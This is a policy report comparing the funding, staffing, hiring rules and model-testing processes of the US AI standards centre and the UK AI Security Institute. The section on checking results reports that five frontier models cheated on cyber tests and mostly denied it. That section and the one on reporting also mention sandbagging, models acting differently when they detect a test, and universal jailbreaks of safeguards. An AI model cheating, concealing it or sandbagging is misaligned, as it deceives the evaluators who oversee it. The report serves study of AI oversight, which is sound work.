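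The eightfold figure better describes late 2026. Britain's £66 million was for a financial year that ended in March, and the American loan was due to run until the end of September. If the loan ended on schedule, the centre began its current fiscal year with a third less money than the year before.

Neither ratio measures testing capacity. Transformer also reports that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff as the centre, a smaller gap than the one in funding. Grants to outsiders account for some of the difference, and higher pay and more computing may account for the rest.

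### What a fully equipped US centre would cost

The most detailed estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. In 2026 it priced two versions of what the centre would need to carry out the tasks in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

The limited version would cost $26 million a year. It could run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models, write baseline standards and send a small team to international standards bodies. The equipped version would cost $84 million. It could test more models more often, work with the intelligence agencies on foreign AI projects and analyse reports of AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure. Its largest item would be $24.6 million for developing tests and standards. Running the tests and monitoring the field would cost $13.7 million.

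The cost of a post can be worked out in a few steps. IFP starts with a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplies this by 1.8 to cover benefits and internal running costs, which gives about $350,000. Then it adds 10% for other overheads, and on top of that total a further 10% for contracts and 8% for computing:

$350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $454,000 per post

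Dividing a budget by this figure gives the number of people it would support, including managers and administrators.

| Yearly budget | Where the figure comes from | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's appropriation for 2026 | 22 |
| $15 million | The same, with half of the loan | 33 |
| $20 million | House Science Committee bill | 44 |
| $26 million | IFP's limited centre | 57 |
| $27 million | Administration's request for 2027 | 59 |
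| $84 million | IFP's equipped centre | 185 |

Computing gets a small share of the funding. A $10 million centre would have less than $700,000 a year to spend on computing, and an $84 million centre would have about $5.7 million.

IFP admits that using one salary for everyone overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior technical staff, some of whom would need more than the ordinary pay ceiling allows. It took the multiplier of 1.8 from NIST's ratio of internal operating costs to salaries, so adding another 10% for overheads may count some costs twice.

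The computing estimate is more doubtful. IFP ties it to the size of the payroll, but the cost depends on how many models the centre tests, how long each run lasts and how often testers repeat it. IFP itself notes that finding a model's highest capabilities takes experiments with different set-ups. A small team that tests AI agents on long tasks could easily need more than 8%.

Recent history suggests that most tests will need major updates sooner than IFP expects, which is after many years. On one benchmark of PhD-level questions, according to Egan and colleagues, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 36% in 2023 to 85% in 2025, which leaves little room to tell stronger models apart. A centre that has to keep replacing its tests can't do what IFP assumes and move its test-builders on to other work.

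The similarity between IFP's $84 million budget and the British one is also weak evidence that the amount is right, because IFP checked its staffing estimates against those of the UK institute, among others.

The model's cost per post is close to the figure in NIST's own plans. NIST asked for $16.05 million to add 34 posts, or about $472,000 each. It budgeted lower salaries, from $143,913 to $169,279 for the specialists, and allocated the difference to things such as research contracts and equipment. NIST also expected hiring to take time, so it counted the 34 posts as only 25 full-time employees in the first year.

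Egan and colleagues, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed $59.2 million a year. Their plan includes 100 employees at $342,000 each, $5 million for computing, and $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel. IFP's formula would support about 130 people on the same budget. The cost per employee and computing's share of the total are nearly the same in both plans. The main difference is how much work would go to outsiders. That choice affects speed because employees can start on a new model as soon as it arrives, while a contractor may first need a new agreement.

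### The 2027 budget

For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, the administration requested $27 million for the centre. NIST describes this as the existing $11 million plus a $16 million increase, which would pay for rapid testing ($11 million) and for research and published evaluations ($5 million). This was the only programme increase in a request that would cut NIST's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million. Much of that cut comes from removing one-off projects that Congress had chosen, but quantum science and biotechnology would also lose about a third of their money. IFP points out that officials prepared the request before the release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two models that sharply raised concern about cyber-attacks.

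The House Science Committee's bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, which is less than the administration asked for. This would only permit the funding, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. According to Transformer, the bill stops at $20 million because a procedural rule bars it from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. Roll Call reported that he said nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has also asked policymakers to increase the centre's funding.

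Congress has not settled the matter since. A House spending bill would give NIST's research programmes $725 million, about $119 million less than in 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its funding bills on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. By the end of November, neither chamber had finished the twelve bills that fund the government (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*).

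Agencies are running on stopgap funding that expires on 11 December. If Congress lets it lapse, it will be the third funding lapse of 2026. Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Senate committee, expected another stopgap until February or March, perhaps with some exceptions. The centre's 34 new posts will have to wait unless it gets an exception.

The administration could find money for the centre without Congress. NIST's leaders can shift funds between laboratories, and IFP estimates that they have discretion over roughly 70% of the agency's main research account. The Commerce Department has a fund for one-off investments, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year, and other agencies could buy evaluations from the centre. Being inside NIST helps the centre here, because a free-standing office would have no larger research budget to draw on. But NIST would have to take the money from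 other laboratories while facing cuts itself.

### Whether money explains the gap in output

NIST forecast that the centre's output would depend closely on its funding. With the full $27 million, it expected the centre to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027, against four without the increase. From 2029, it expected twelve with the increase and five without. So about two and a half times the budget would bring roughly twice as many reports, or slightly more. An agency asking for money has a reason to promise results, but the relationship is plausible, since every test takes staff time. Using IFP's cost figures, the centre's appropriation pays for about 22 people, while the UK institute reports more than 100 technical staff. From staffing alone, the UK institute could be expected to test more models and find more vulnerabilities, whatever department it sat in.

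Money does much less to explain why the centre stopped publishing model reports. The administration halted them in the middle of a fiscal year, and releasing a finished report costs very little. NIST's target of eight published reports means little while that policy lasts. A small budget also doesn't seem to have delayed the centre's start much, since it fell well behind the British body only at the testing stage, which requires more specialists and computing.

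The effects of money and structure are hard to separate, because being inside NIST also meant the centre had to compete for a share of NIST's budget. Money probably accounts for most of the difference in how much testing the centre and the UK institute do, but the comparison can't rule out that a better-funded centre would still have moved slowly under NIST's rules. Giving the centre $84 million and leaving it in NIST would be a much better way to find out. If it then matched the UK institute's testing within two or three years, there would be little reason to blame NIST for the earlier gap.

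## How institutes recruit and keep technical staff

Once an institute has money for a post, it still has to get the vacancy approved, offer a salary the rules allow, choose a candidate and wait for security checks. American federal agencies often take six to nine months to fill critical technical roles, while private technology companies can do it in weeks, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Reforming Federal Hiring for Tech Policy Talent* (2025). At that pace, a researcher hired to test a particular model could easily arrive after the developer had replaced it.

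### Britain's growth from one researcher to more than 100

When Ian Hogarth took over the British taskforce in June 2023, the science department employed one researcher with frontier AI experience, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join in April. Eleven weeks after Hogarth started, the taskforce had its first research team. The figures below come from its progress reports and the institute's website.

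| Date | Technical researchers or staff | Combined years of frontier AI experience |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 September 2023 | Not given | More than 50 |
| 30 October 2023 | Not given | 150 |
| 5 February 2024 | 23 | 168 |
| 20 May 2024 | More than 30 | Not given |
| November 2026 | More than 100 | Not given |

*AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024), the third progress report, seems to give 23 as the size of the whole team, but a later summary on the AI Security Institute's website describes the 23 as new since October. The first reading is more likely because the team's combined experience grew by only 18 years over that winter, which would be less than a year for each of 23 new arrivals.

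The institute added nearly three people a month in its first 11 months and at least two a month in the two and a half years after that. Its hiring has therefore been steadier than its reputation for a sudden start suggests. The comparison is rough because the early figures count researchers, while the latest counts "technical staff", which may include engineers who do no research.

Borrowing people helped the taskforce start quickly. Yarin Gal became research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford. David Krueger came from Cambridge to help plan the research, and two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, joined on secondment, a temporary loan from their employer. None of them had to give up a career to help. The taskforce also worked with 11 outside organisations by the end of October 2023 and more than 20 by February, some of which helped build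 its tests. The total for combined experience may have counted part-time academics in full, in which case the early figures overstate how much work the team could do.

The Frontier AI Taskforce called persuading leading AI researchers to join the government the "hardest challenge" it had faced. Pay for these researchers had risen sharply, and AI companies could also offer prestige and the chance to learn from the best in the field. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," Hogarth wrote. The mission was to build the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier models.

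Hiring well-known researchers early made the offer more credible. Hogarth recalled that a potential recruit said in July 2023, "I don't know if you'll ever get someone like Geoffrey Irving". Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, joined about seven months later. Hogarth used the announcement to invite applications from anyone who wanted to work with Irving. Senior researchers can also judge other candidates, which career officials often can't.

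In May 2024 the UK institute announced an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit people who did not want to leave California. It planned to start with a research director and a team of technical staff, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. The announcement did not include the number of posts, so it is hard to judge how much the office contributed to the institute's later growth. The US centre also has a San Francisco office, so location does little to explain why the UK institute grew larger.

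### From vacancy to first day

British departments must normally appoint civil servants on merit after an open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates these appointments, limits how many exceptions they can make. Its *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes a pilot in which the Commission raised the science department's limit so that the institute could recruit specialists. The institute first had to improve its hiring processes and reporting. The Commission also publishes the exceptions it approves for more senior posts, so outsiders can see how often the department uses them.

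The Civil Service Commission calls this "earned autonomy" and has since extended the approach to other organisations. The institute's freedom came from a regulator's permission, so an older agency could in principle ask for the same. The institute may have got permission more easily because it was new and had the prime minister's attention.

The AI Security Institute also needed a special arrangement for pay. Its July 2026 job advert, *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, lists five levels of pay from £65,000 to £145,000. Each combines an ordinary base salary with a "technical allowance". At the top level, the allowance of £70,395 nearly doubles the base salary of £74,605. The employer also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension, but nothing on the allowance.

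The arrangement lets the UK institute pay much more than some other public-interest employers. In June 2026 the Alan Turing Institute offered between £45,505 and £51,465 for a post in a government-backed programme on AI security. The lowest level listed for the UK institute's security engineer post pays at least £13,000 more, though the jobs may differ in seniority.

In the United States, most federal employees are on the General Schedule, a pay scale that was capped at $195,200 in 2025. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a paper for the America First Policy Institute, explains how agencies can pay more. They can add awards and bonuses, some of which need approval from the Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel office. Total pay still can't exceed $250,600 unless that office grants "critical position pay". Mahmood puts median pay for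 software engineers at AI companies above $500,000.

At $1.34 to the pound, the top British salary of £145,000 is worth about $194,000, almost exactly the General Schedule ceiling. So the UK institute did not grow larger by paying much more than the American institute legally could. Its salaries are probably more competitive in London than the same pay would be in San Francisco, and its ordinary offers include the special allowance, whereas an American manager may need approval for a large bonus. But both institutes pay far less than the companies whose models they test.

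NIST can already select candidates for technical AI roles faster by using direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip most of the usual federal rules on ranking and selecting applicants. The personnel office has authorised it for these roles until 2028. Mahmood thinks attracting suitable candidates is now a bigger problem than selecting them.

The pool of candidates is also smaller in the United States. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, the centre employs only US citizens. Mahmood describes the staff of American AI developers as mostly foreign nationals. If that is right, the citizenship rule excludes most people with relevant company experience, regardless of pay. Similar rules cover most of the federal civil service, so moving the centre out of NIST would probably not help.

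The AI Security Institute, by contrast, can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Some jobs need no security vetting. For the others, the two lower levels of national security vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain and the highest usually requires ten, though the July advert for a security engineer asked for five. A researcher who moves from California can therefore start on unclassified work soon after arriving, but may have to wait years to work on the most sensitive questions.

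US security clearances are slow to obtain, even for citizens. In *Building AI Surge Capacity*, the think tank LawAI estimates that a Secret clearance takes several months, and that a Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence takes from six months to more than a year. Past drug use can disqualify candidates or deter them from applying, which LawAI thinks is a particular problem in Silicon Valley.

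The last column of the next table is a judgement about which obstacles come from the centre's position inside NIST.

| Step | UK institute | US centre | Would leaving NIST help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to hire | Multi-year budget, within a ministry's controls | Yearly budget, NIST's and Commerce's controls | Partly: fewer approvals, but Congress would still set the budget |
| Pay | Base salary plus a large technical allowance | Federal ceiling, with limited bonuses | Only with a special exemption |
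| Selection | Open competition, with a raised allowance for exceptions | Direct-hire authority for AI roles | Little |
| Nationality and clearance | Almost any nationality for technical roles; vetting depends on the job | Citizens only; clearances can take months | Probably not |
| Temporary staff | Secondments and part-time academics | Guest researchers, university and non-profit assignments | It could hurt, if the centre lost access to NIST's schemes |

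Most of the obstacles to recruiting and keeping technical staff in the US are government-wide rules, which would also apply to a new agency unless Congress wrote exemptions into its founding law. The House committee's proposal to exempt up to 15 experts from personnel rules would help recruitment more than moving the centre to a different parent body would, and 15 people would be a large share of the centre's staff.

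### The size of the US centre

Mahmood's estimate that the centre had 20 to 30 full-time employees in March 2026 is the best available. It roughly fits the 22 posts implied by the Institute for Progress's cost model and the staffing gap that Transformer reported. None of these is an official headcount, and they may count guest researchers and other temporary staff differently.

The centre has probably shrunk since, although ABC News reported departures without saying how many. Reuters reported a plan to transfer three senior officials to the White House, which would take at least a tenth of such a small staff. The officials might keep working on the same subjects, but their former teams would have less senior help.

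The centre has also stopped recruiting, at least officially. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited software engineers, biologists and security experts to get in touch about federal jobs, guest research and other arrangements. By 30 September 2026, the last day of the fiscal year, NIST listed all six of the centre's teams as not hiring. Uncertainty over the next budget and the lack of a permanent director are both plausible reasons. One team was still taking part in a fellowship programme run through the National Academies, so the centre can still bring in researchers while its own posts are closed.

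The threat to the centre's staff began in early 2025. In February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST's probationary employees expected to be dismissed imminently and described the institute as "gutted". Fortune (2025) reported planned cuts of up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff. Probationary employees are mainly recent recruits, who have weaker job protection. Most of the institute's staff were in this group because it was founded only in late 2023, so cutting probationary employees would have hit it much harder than NIST's older laboratories.

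The early reports were too bleak, since Axios later wrote that the institute had narrowly escaped major cuts. But NIST as a whole had lost more than 700 positions by early 2026, through resignations and other departures, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). Its Information Technology Laboratory, one of the centre's partners, lost about 89 people, almost a quarter of its staff, and had 289 left. David Hawes, who manages NIST's programme for checking encryption products, told an advisory board that the programme's backlog would be much shorter without the losses.

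The 2025 episode shows why a new team inside an old agency is vulnerable to job cuts. Its staff are recent recruits with weak job protection, and cuts to the parent agency affect them even if nobody has objected to the team's work. A separate agency would have avoided the parent's cuts, but its new staff would still have had weak job protection.

### Bringing in outside experts during a crisis

Permanent hiring is too slow if a dangerous model leaks or an AI agent starts attacking infrastructure. LawAI therefore proposes surge schemes, which would bring outside experts into government within days or weeks to serve for short periods. It argues that the government could not afford to keep hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries, and that people working at AI companies and research groups have the most current knowledge. With a surge scheme, the government could also call on different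 specialists for a cyberattack than for a biological threat.

Each of the three existing legal routes has a drawback. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university or non-profit can lend someone to an agency and share the cost, but for-profit companies can't take part. Agencies can appoint company employees as experts or consultants, but these appointees may not do work that regular staff already do. An outside specialist hired this way could probably advise the centre on a difficult test but not join the team that runs it. Schedule A, a set of exceptions to competitive hiring, allows a wider range of work but has no arrangement for sharing the cost. All three routinely take three to six months.

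LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a reserve corps whose members would get clearances before any emergency, train together regularly, and serve for short periods with job protection like that of military reservists. Mahmood proposes a similar reserve whose members could work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their companies. Keeping contractors on retainer would be simpler, though LawAI doubts it would fill every gap.

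A reserve of outside experts could fail in an emergency. If the emergency concerned one company's model, the people who understood that model best would work for the company, which would need them for its own response. Experts from rival companies might be available, but they would have a commercial interest in the result. University and non-profit researchers have fewer commercial ties, but they may never have worked on a model of that size.

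Reservists would also need a permanent team to maintain the tests, keep up the agreements that give access to models, and know which expert to call. Frequent model releases create routine work that an institute can't treat as a series of emergencies. LawAI accepts that permanent capacity matters and presents surge hiring as a separate task. For an institute as small as the American one, a reserve would be useful, but a few more permanent testers would probably do more to shorten its ordinary turnaround time.

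In its first months, the British taskforce relied on something like a surge, with borrowed academics and outside organisations working towards the Bletchley summit. The government then built on that early work to set up a permanent team. The US Tech Force, announced in December 2025, falls between these two approaches. It places cohorts of 1,000 fellows in federal agencies for one or two years, and Mahmood wants the centre to have preferential access to them. A fellow could learn the work in two years, but the centre would then have to find them a permanent post or replace them.

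### Retention and the revolving door

Outsiders have only scattered evidence of how long institute staff stay. Krueger returned to academic work and advocacy after about six months. The taskforce announced Rumman Chowdhury's appointment as a research director in October 2023, but she had stepped back by February 2024, partly to focus on other projects. Of the three research directors the institute named that month, only Christopher Summerfield appears among the leaders on the AI Security Institute's website in late 2026, though the list may omit people who still work there. It still includes Hogarth as chair and Jade Leung, who joined from OpenAI in 2023, as vice-chair. A newer research director, Pawan Mudigonda, came from Google DeepMind. The institute seems able to replace senior people, which may matter more than keeping each of them for many years.

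Over two years, an engineer at the top of the UK institute's advertised scale would earn about $600,000 less than Mahmood's figure for median company pay. The institute's attractions include freedom from product deadlines, opportunities to publish, and access to unreleased models from several competing developers, which no single developer would provide. The US centre can offer similar access, but the halt to its published reports on models makes it harder for its researchers to build a public reputation.

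Staff who join an institute from an AI company know how companies train models and where a safeguard is likely to be weak. But they may also have friends at the company, own its shares, or hope to return. They could be slow to press an awkward finding, or could later take knowledge of the government's private tests to a developer that wants its models to pass them. The hope of a company job can also make testers look harder for flaws, since finding a serious one is a good way to impress a future employer. Outsiders can't easily tell which effect is stronger, because many findings stay private.

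The British taskforce applied the science department's conflict-of-interest policy and the standard civil-service rules on jobs after leaving. American officials often have to sell shares that conflict with their work. This can be a large sacrifice for AI researchers, who may hold much of their wealth in stock options or other stakes in a private company. LawAI notes that selling is especially unattractive to someone joining for a few months, and that restrictions after government service can last far longer than the service itself.

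Stricter rules would deprive the institutes of expertise, because there are only a few leading developers. Barring former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees from testing those companies' models would exclude some of the best-informed people from the work. Having someone without ties to the company check the findings would sacrifice less expertise. The UK institute probably has enough people to do that routinely, but the US centre's 20 to 30 employees are spread over six teams, and some of those teams may have nobody suitable to spare.

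## How an institute tests a model, from access to findings

An institute goes through roughly the same steps each time it tests a new model. It agrees terms with the developer, gets the model running, chooses the tests, works out how to get the model's best performance, checks the results and tells the developer what it found. If the developer then changes the model, the institute may test it again. Some of the delays are organisational, so more staff or fewer approvals would shorten them. Others are scientific and would slow any institute, whatever its parent body.

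### Getting access

Delays in getting access are almost entirely organisational. The UK institute has no legal power to make a company share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*), so it depends on the companies' goodwill. Some companies have agreed in writing to cooperate. Beaumont (2025) reported in *Our 2025 year in review* that the British government had memorandums of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, all of which included commitments to work with the institute. Google DeepMind had agreed a research partnership that covered shared data and joint publications.

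A standing agreement should speed up later tests, because lawyers can settle confidentiality and security once instead of for every model. But it doesn't guarantee that the institute will receive the next model. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Three days later, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep these models from the British testers until American authorities had tested them. Claude Opus 5.5 was the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to the UK institute.

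The administration then reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption was probably longer, because the request covered models released on 22 September.

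Reorganising the UK institute would not have prevented this delay, because while the request stood, the British timetable depended on how quickly American agencies, presumably including the small US centre, finished their tests. The American tests are voluntary too. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported in August that the White House had completed a framework for them. Only the EU AI Office can require access by law.

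### Getting the model running

To test a closed model, an institute normally sends tasks to a copy on the developer's servers. The developer also has to turn off some of the filters that block dangerous requests, because otherwise the testers would be measuring the filters as well as the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) can have these filters disabled because it is a "trusted testing partner", according to its *Incident Report*. Providing this access takes some of the developer's engineering time just before a release, when engineers are busiest.

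Testing before release also means testing an unfinished product. In November 2025 the UK institute published results for a "pre-release snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5, a copy of the model from one point in its development. If the developer keeps training the model after the snapshot, some findings may no longer apply, and the testers have to decide which tests to repeat.

An institute needs no permission to test an open-weight model, but it has to run the model itself. When the US centre, then called CAISI, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it ran the model on specialised chips in the cloud with the developer's recommended settings. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own benchmark results to rule out errors in the set-up, which can make a model look weaker than it is. This check added some time to the testing.

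Problems with running a model can also limit what an institute tests. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested it together before then, but they ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted (CAISI, 2026). Its overall cyber score therefore came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks and had a wider margin of error than other models' scores.

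### Choosing and reusing tests

In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung, leaders of the UK institute, described three ways of testing a model. Automated benchmarks put hundreds of questions to a model and give a quick reading of its abilities. In red-teaming, experts work through a dangerous scenario with the model in depth. In human uplift studies, which resemble clinical trials, people such as novices or computing students try potentially harmful tasks with AI's help. An institute can run a benchmark in the short time before a release, but an uplift study needs volunteers and is much harder to fit in.

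Staff at the UK institute spent thousands of hours building its first test suites. The work is largely scientific, because someone has to decide what a dangerous ability looks like and how to measure it safely. An institute that does this work in advance can start testing as soon as it gets a model, but it needs money and permanent staff between releases to do so.

The UK institute's open-source platform, Inspect, makes test suites easier to reuse. A test in Inspect consists of tasks, a procedure for the model to work on them, and a method of scoring the answers. Testers can run the same test on another model by changing little more than the model's name. Related tools help them isolate AI agents from other computers and build cyber tests. Without a shared platform, each team would have to write its own software to connect to models, record their answers and restart failed runs.

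Other institutes also benefit from software built by the UK's AI Security Institute. The US centre used Inspect's built-in agent in its DeepSeek V4 evaluation, so it did not have to build one. For Kimi K3, the two institutes used "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network the UK institute had built for earlier tests. The UK institute also ran the same cyber suites on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and planned to run them on Kimi K3 once its weights were public. It is hard to say how much time this saves, but the US centre's small budget gives it good reason to use software the UK has already funded.

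Reusing tests also makes results comparable across models. The UK institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports results on easier tasks for models released since November 2022, but its results on harder tasks start with models from August 2025. The law firm Stephenson Harwood was therefore only partly right when it wrote that the institute could compare Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with earlier models because it had run the same cyber tests since 2023.

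No model could complete the institute's expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The institute concluded that simulated networks without active defenders would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the strongest models. Reusing a test suite therefore saves an institute time for a few rounds of testing, after which it has to replace the suite.

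Choosing tests in advance also protects an institute from accusations of bias. The US centre committed itself to a suite before it saw DeepSeek V4's results, so nobody could accuse it of picking the benchmarks that made a Chinese model look bad. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 performed about as well as American models released two months earlier, but it was about eight months behind on the centre's suite, which included private tests that DeepSeek could not have prepared for.

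### Drawing out a model's full ability

A model's score depends on how much help and time the testers give it. Testers usually set the time limit in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The UK institute allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its easier hacking tasks, 50 million on the harder ones, and 100 million on its simulated networks. Mythos Preview was still improving at the 100-million limit, and the institute expected it to do better with more. Because a higher limit might still raise the score, testers need to decide beforehand how much evidence is enough.

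They also need to repeat each test, because a model that succeeds once may fail the next time. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 out of 10 attempts. If *p* is the success rate and *n* the number of attempts, the standard error, a measure of how much the result could vary by chance, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.3 × 0.7/10) ≈ 0.14

The success rate is therefore 30%, give or take roughly 14 percentage points, and halving that uncertainty would take four times as many attempts. Ten attempts at the full limit use up to a billion tokens. Precise estimates require repeated attempts, but the waiting time also depends on how much computing an institute can afford to run at once. The AI Security Institute has released a tool called optstop, which ends a test once the estimate is precise enough and uses the computing saved on less certain results.

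The US centre saves effort with a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, it has an even chance of solving it. Once the centre has estimated the difficulties from earlier models, it can place a new model on the same scale without running every task. For DeepSeek V4, it ran only some of its 285 hacking challenges and estimated the full score from those.

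The centre reports the results on a scale where 400 points mean a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times DeepSeek V4's. The method assumes that a task that is harder for one model is harder for all of them, so a model with unusual strengths and weaknesses could get a misleading score, especially if the testers ran only a few tasks.

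### Checking the results

Someone then has to read what the model did, because a high score can be wrong. The UK institute checked five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks and found that all five had cheated and that most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A score can also be too low, so the institute has been developing ways to detect sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability during a test.

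Testing whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance is harder than testing what it can do. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes such tests as "still nascent". A model may also behave differently if it has worked out that it is being tested.

An institute can use software to sort through records of a model's actions, but experts have to examine the doubtful cases. The wait for an expert often has organisational causes. An institute with one biologist will take longer than an institute with five, and a biologist who is still waiting for security clearance can't help with the most sensitive findings.

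### Reporting to the developer and testing again

Testers have a strong reason to tell the developer about a serious weakness informally, before they write a polished paper, so that the developer can fix it in time. According to Beaumont, the UK institute's tests of biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past a model's safeguards for many different requests. Beaumont says this work led to concrete fixes, but gives no dates for the reports or the fixes.

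A new version of a model can require a new test within weeks. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and by 13 May the UK institute had published results for a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that the newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts each, the rise from three successes to six could easily be chance. The newer version also completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which is stronger evidence of improvement because no model had done so before. The institute could test the newer version quickly because both networks already existed.

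Developers credit some of the institutes' findings in system cards, the documents in which they report a model's tests and risks. In 2026, Transformer found several credits for the UK institute and none for the US centre, which fits the difference in staffing. These credits are better evidence than an institute's own count because developers have no obvious reason to exaggerate the UK institute's work. But developers decide what to publish, and the US centre may have given them sensitive findings that neither side wanted to make public. Each card also covers only one model, so the comparison doesn't show that the US centre has never found a vulnerability.

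### How many models and how quickly

The UK institute tested 16 models in its first year, to November 2024, according to Ilott and Leung. By December 2025 the total had passed 30, so it had tested at least 15 more in its second year, about as many as in its first, although its staff had been growing. Each test had probably become more demanding, since the institute was giving models far more tokens on its hardest tasks. The totals include models that were already public, so they don't show how many the institute tested before release.

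The institute ran some of these tests jointly with its US counterpart. The two signed an agreement in April 2024 to coordinate their testing, and had completed several joint exercises by November. Late that year they published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Sharing the work can spare a developer from answering the same questions twice, but the two institutes then have to agree on methods and wording.

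Since then, the US centre, CAISI, has mainly published evaluations of Chinese models. The first, on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI ran this evaluation because President Trump's AI Action Plan had ordered it, so the age of the DeepSeek models shows little about how fast it worked. The dates of later evaluations are a better measure of CAISI's speed.

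| Model | Tested by | Starting date | Findings | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | US centre | Released 6 November 2025 | Published 12 December 2025 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | US centre | Testing began in April 2026 | Published 1 May 2026 | At most 30 from the start of testing |
| GLM-5.2 | US centre | Released 16 June 2026 | Completed 8 July, published 17 July 2026 | 22 to completion, 31 to publication |
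| Kimi K3 | Both institutes | Released 16 July 2026 | Published 23 July 2026 | 7 |

The dates for Kimi K2 Thinking come from CAISI, and those for GLM-5.2 from CAISI (2026). The centre seems to be getting faster, but the Kimi K3 report was a preliminary look at one subject, while the GLM-5.2 assessment ran to 21 pages and also covered safeguards and security. Working with the UK institute may also have helped. There are too few cases to tell how much of the improvement came from better organisation and how much from doing less.

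GLM-5.2 is the most informative case because its testing and publication have separate dates. The centre took nine days to publish the completed assessment, and that part of the delay was presumably organisational. CAISI (2026) is dated 8 July but includes the company's market value on 17 July, so staff were still editing it during that time. Both July reports came out after the administration halted the centre's model reports in June, so the halt can't have covered every report.

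The table leaves out closed models because their access dates are seldom public. The UK institute's published results for Mythos Preview, for example, don't include the date its early access began. Some of the US centre's work on American models appears only as a comparison in its reports on Chinese ones. In the DeepSeek V4 report, GPT-5.5 solved 71% of the hacking challenges, against 32% for DeepSeek's model. The testers compared Kimi K3 with American models whose safeguards had been disabled, and the best of those completed The Last Ones in six or seven of ten attempts.

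How much a month's delay matters depends on what the findings are for. In February 2026 the UK institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, down from eight months in its November estimate. At the newer rate, capabilities grow by about 16% a month. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A report on an open-weight model is still useful a month late, but a month's delay in testing a closed model could easily mean missing its release.

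### Private evaluators inside the companies

Some non-government evaluators now have special access too. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit evaluator formerly called ARC Evals, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other evaluators that let it redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

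An evaluator working inside a company can follow a model through its development and ask the engineers about a strange result the same day. A government institute that receives a finished or nearly finished model has to do more of its work in the last few weeks before release. Embedded evaluators may therefore find some problems sooner, and they don't have to be hired through a civil-service process.

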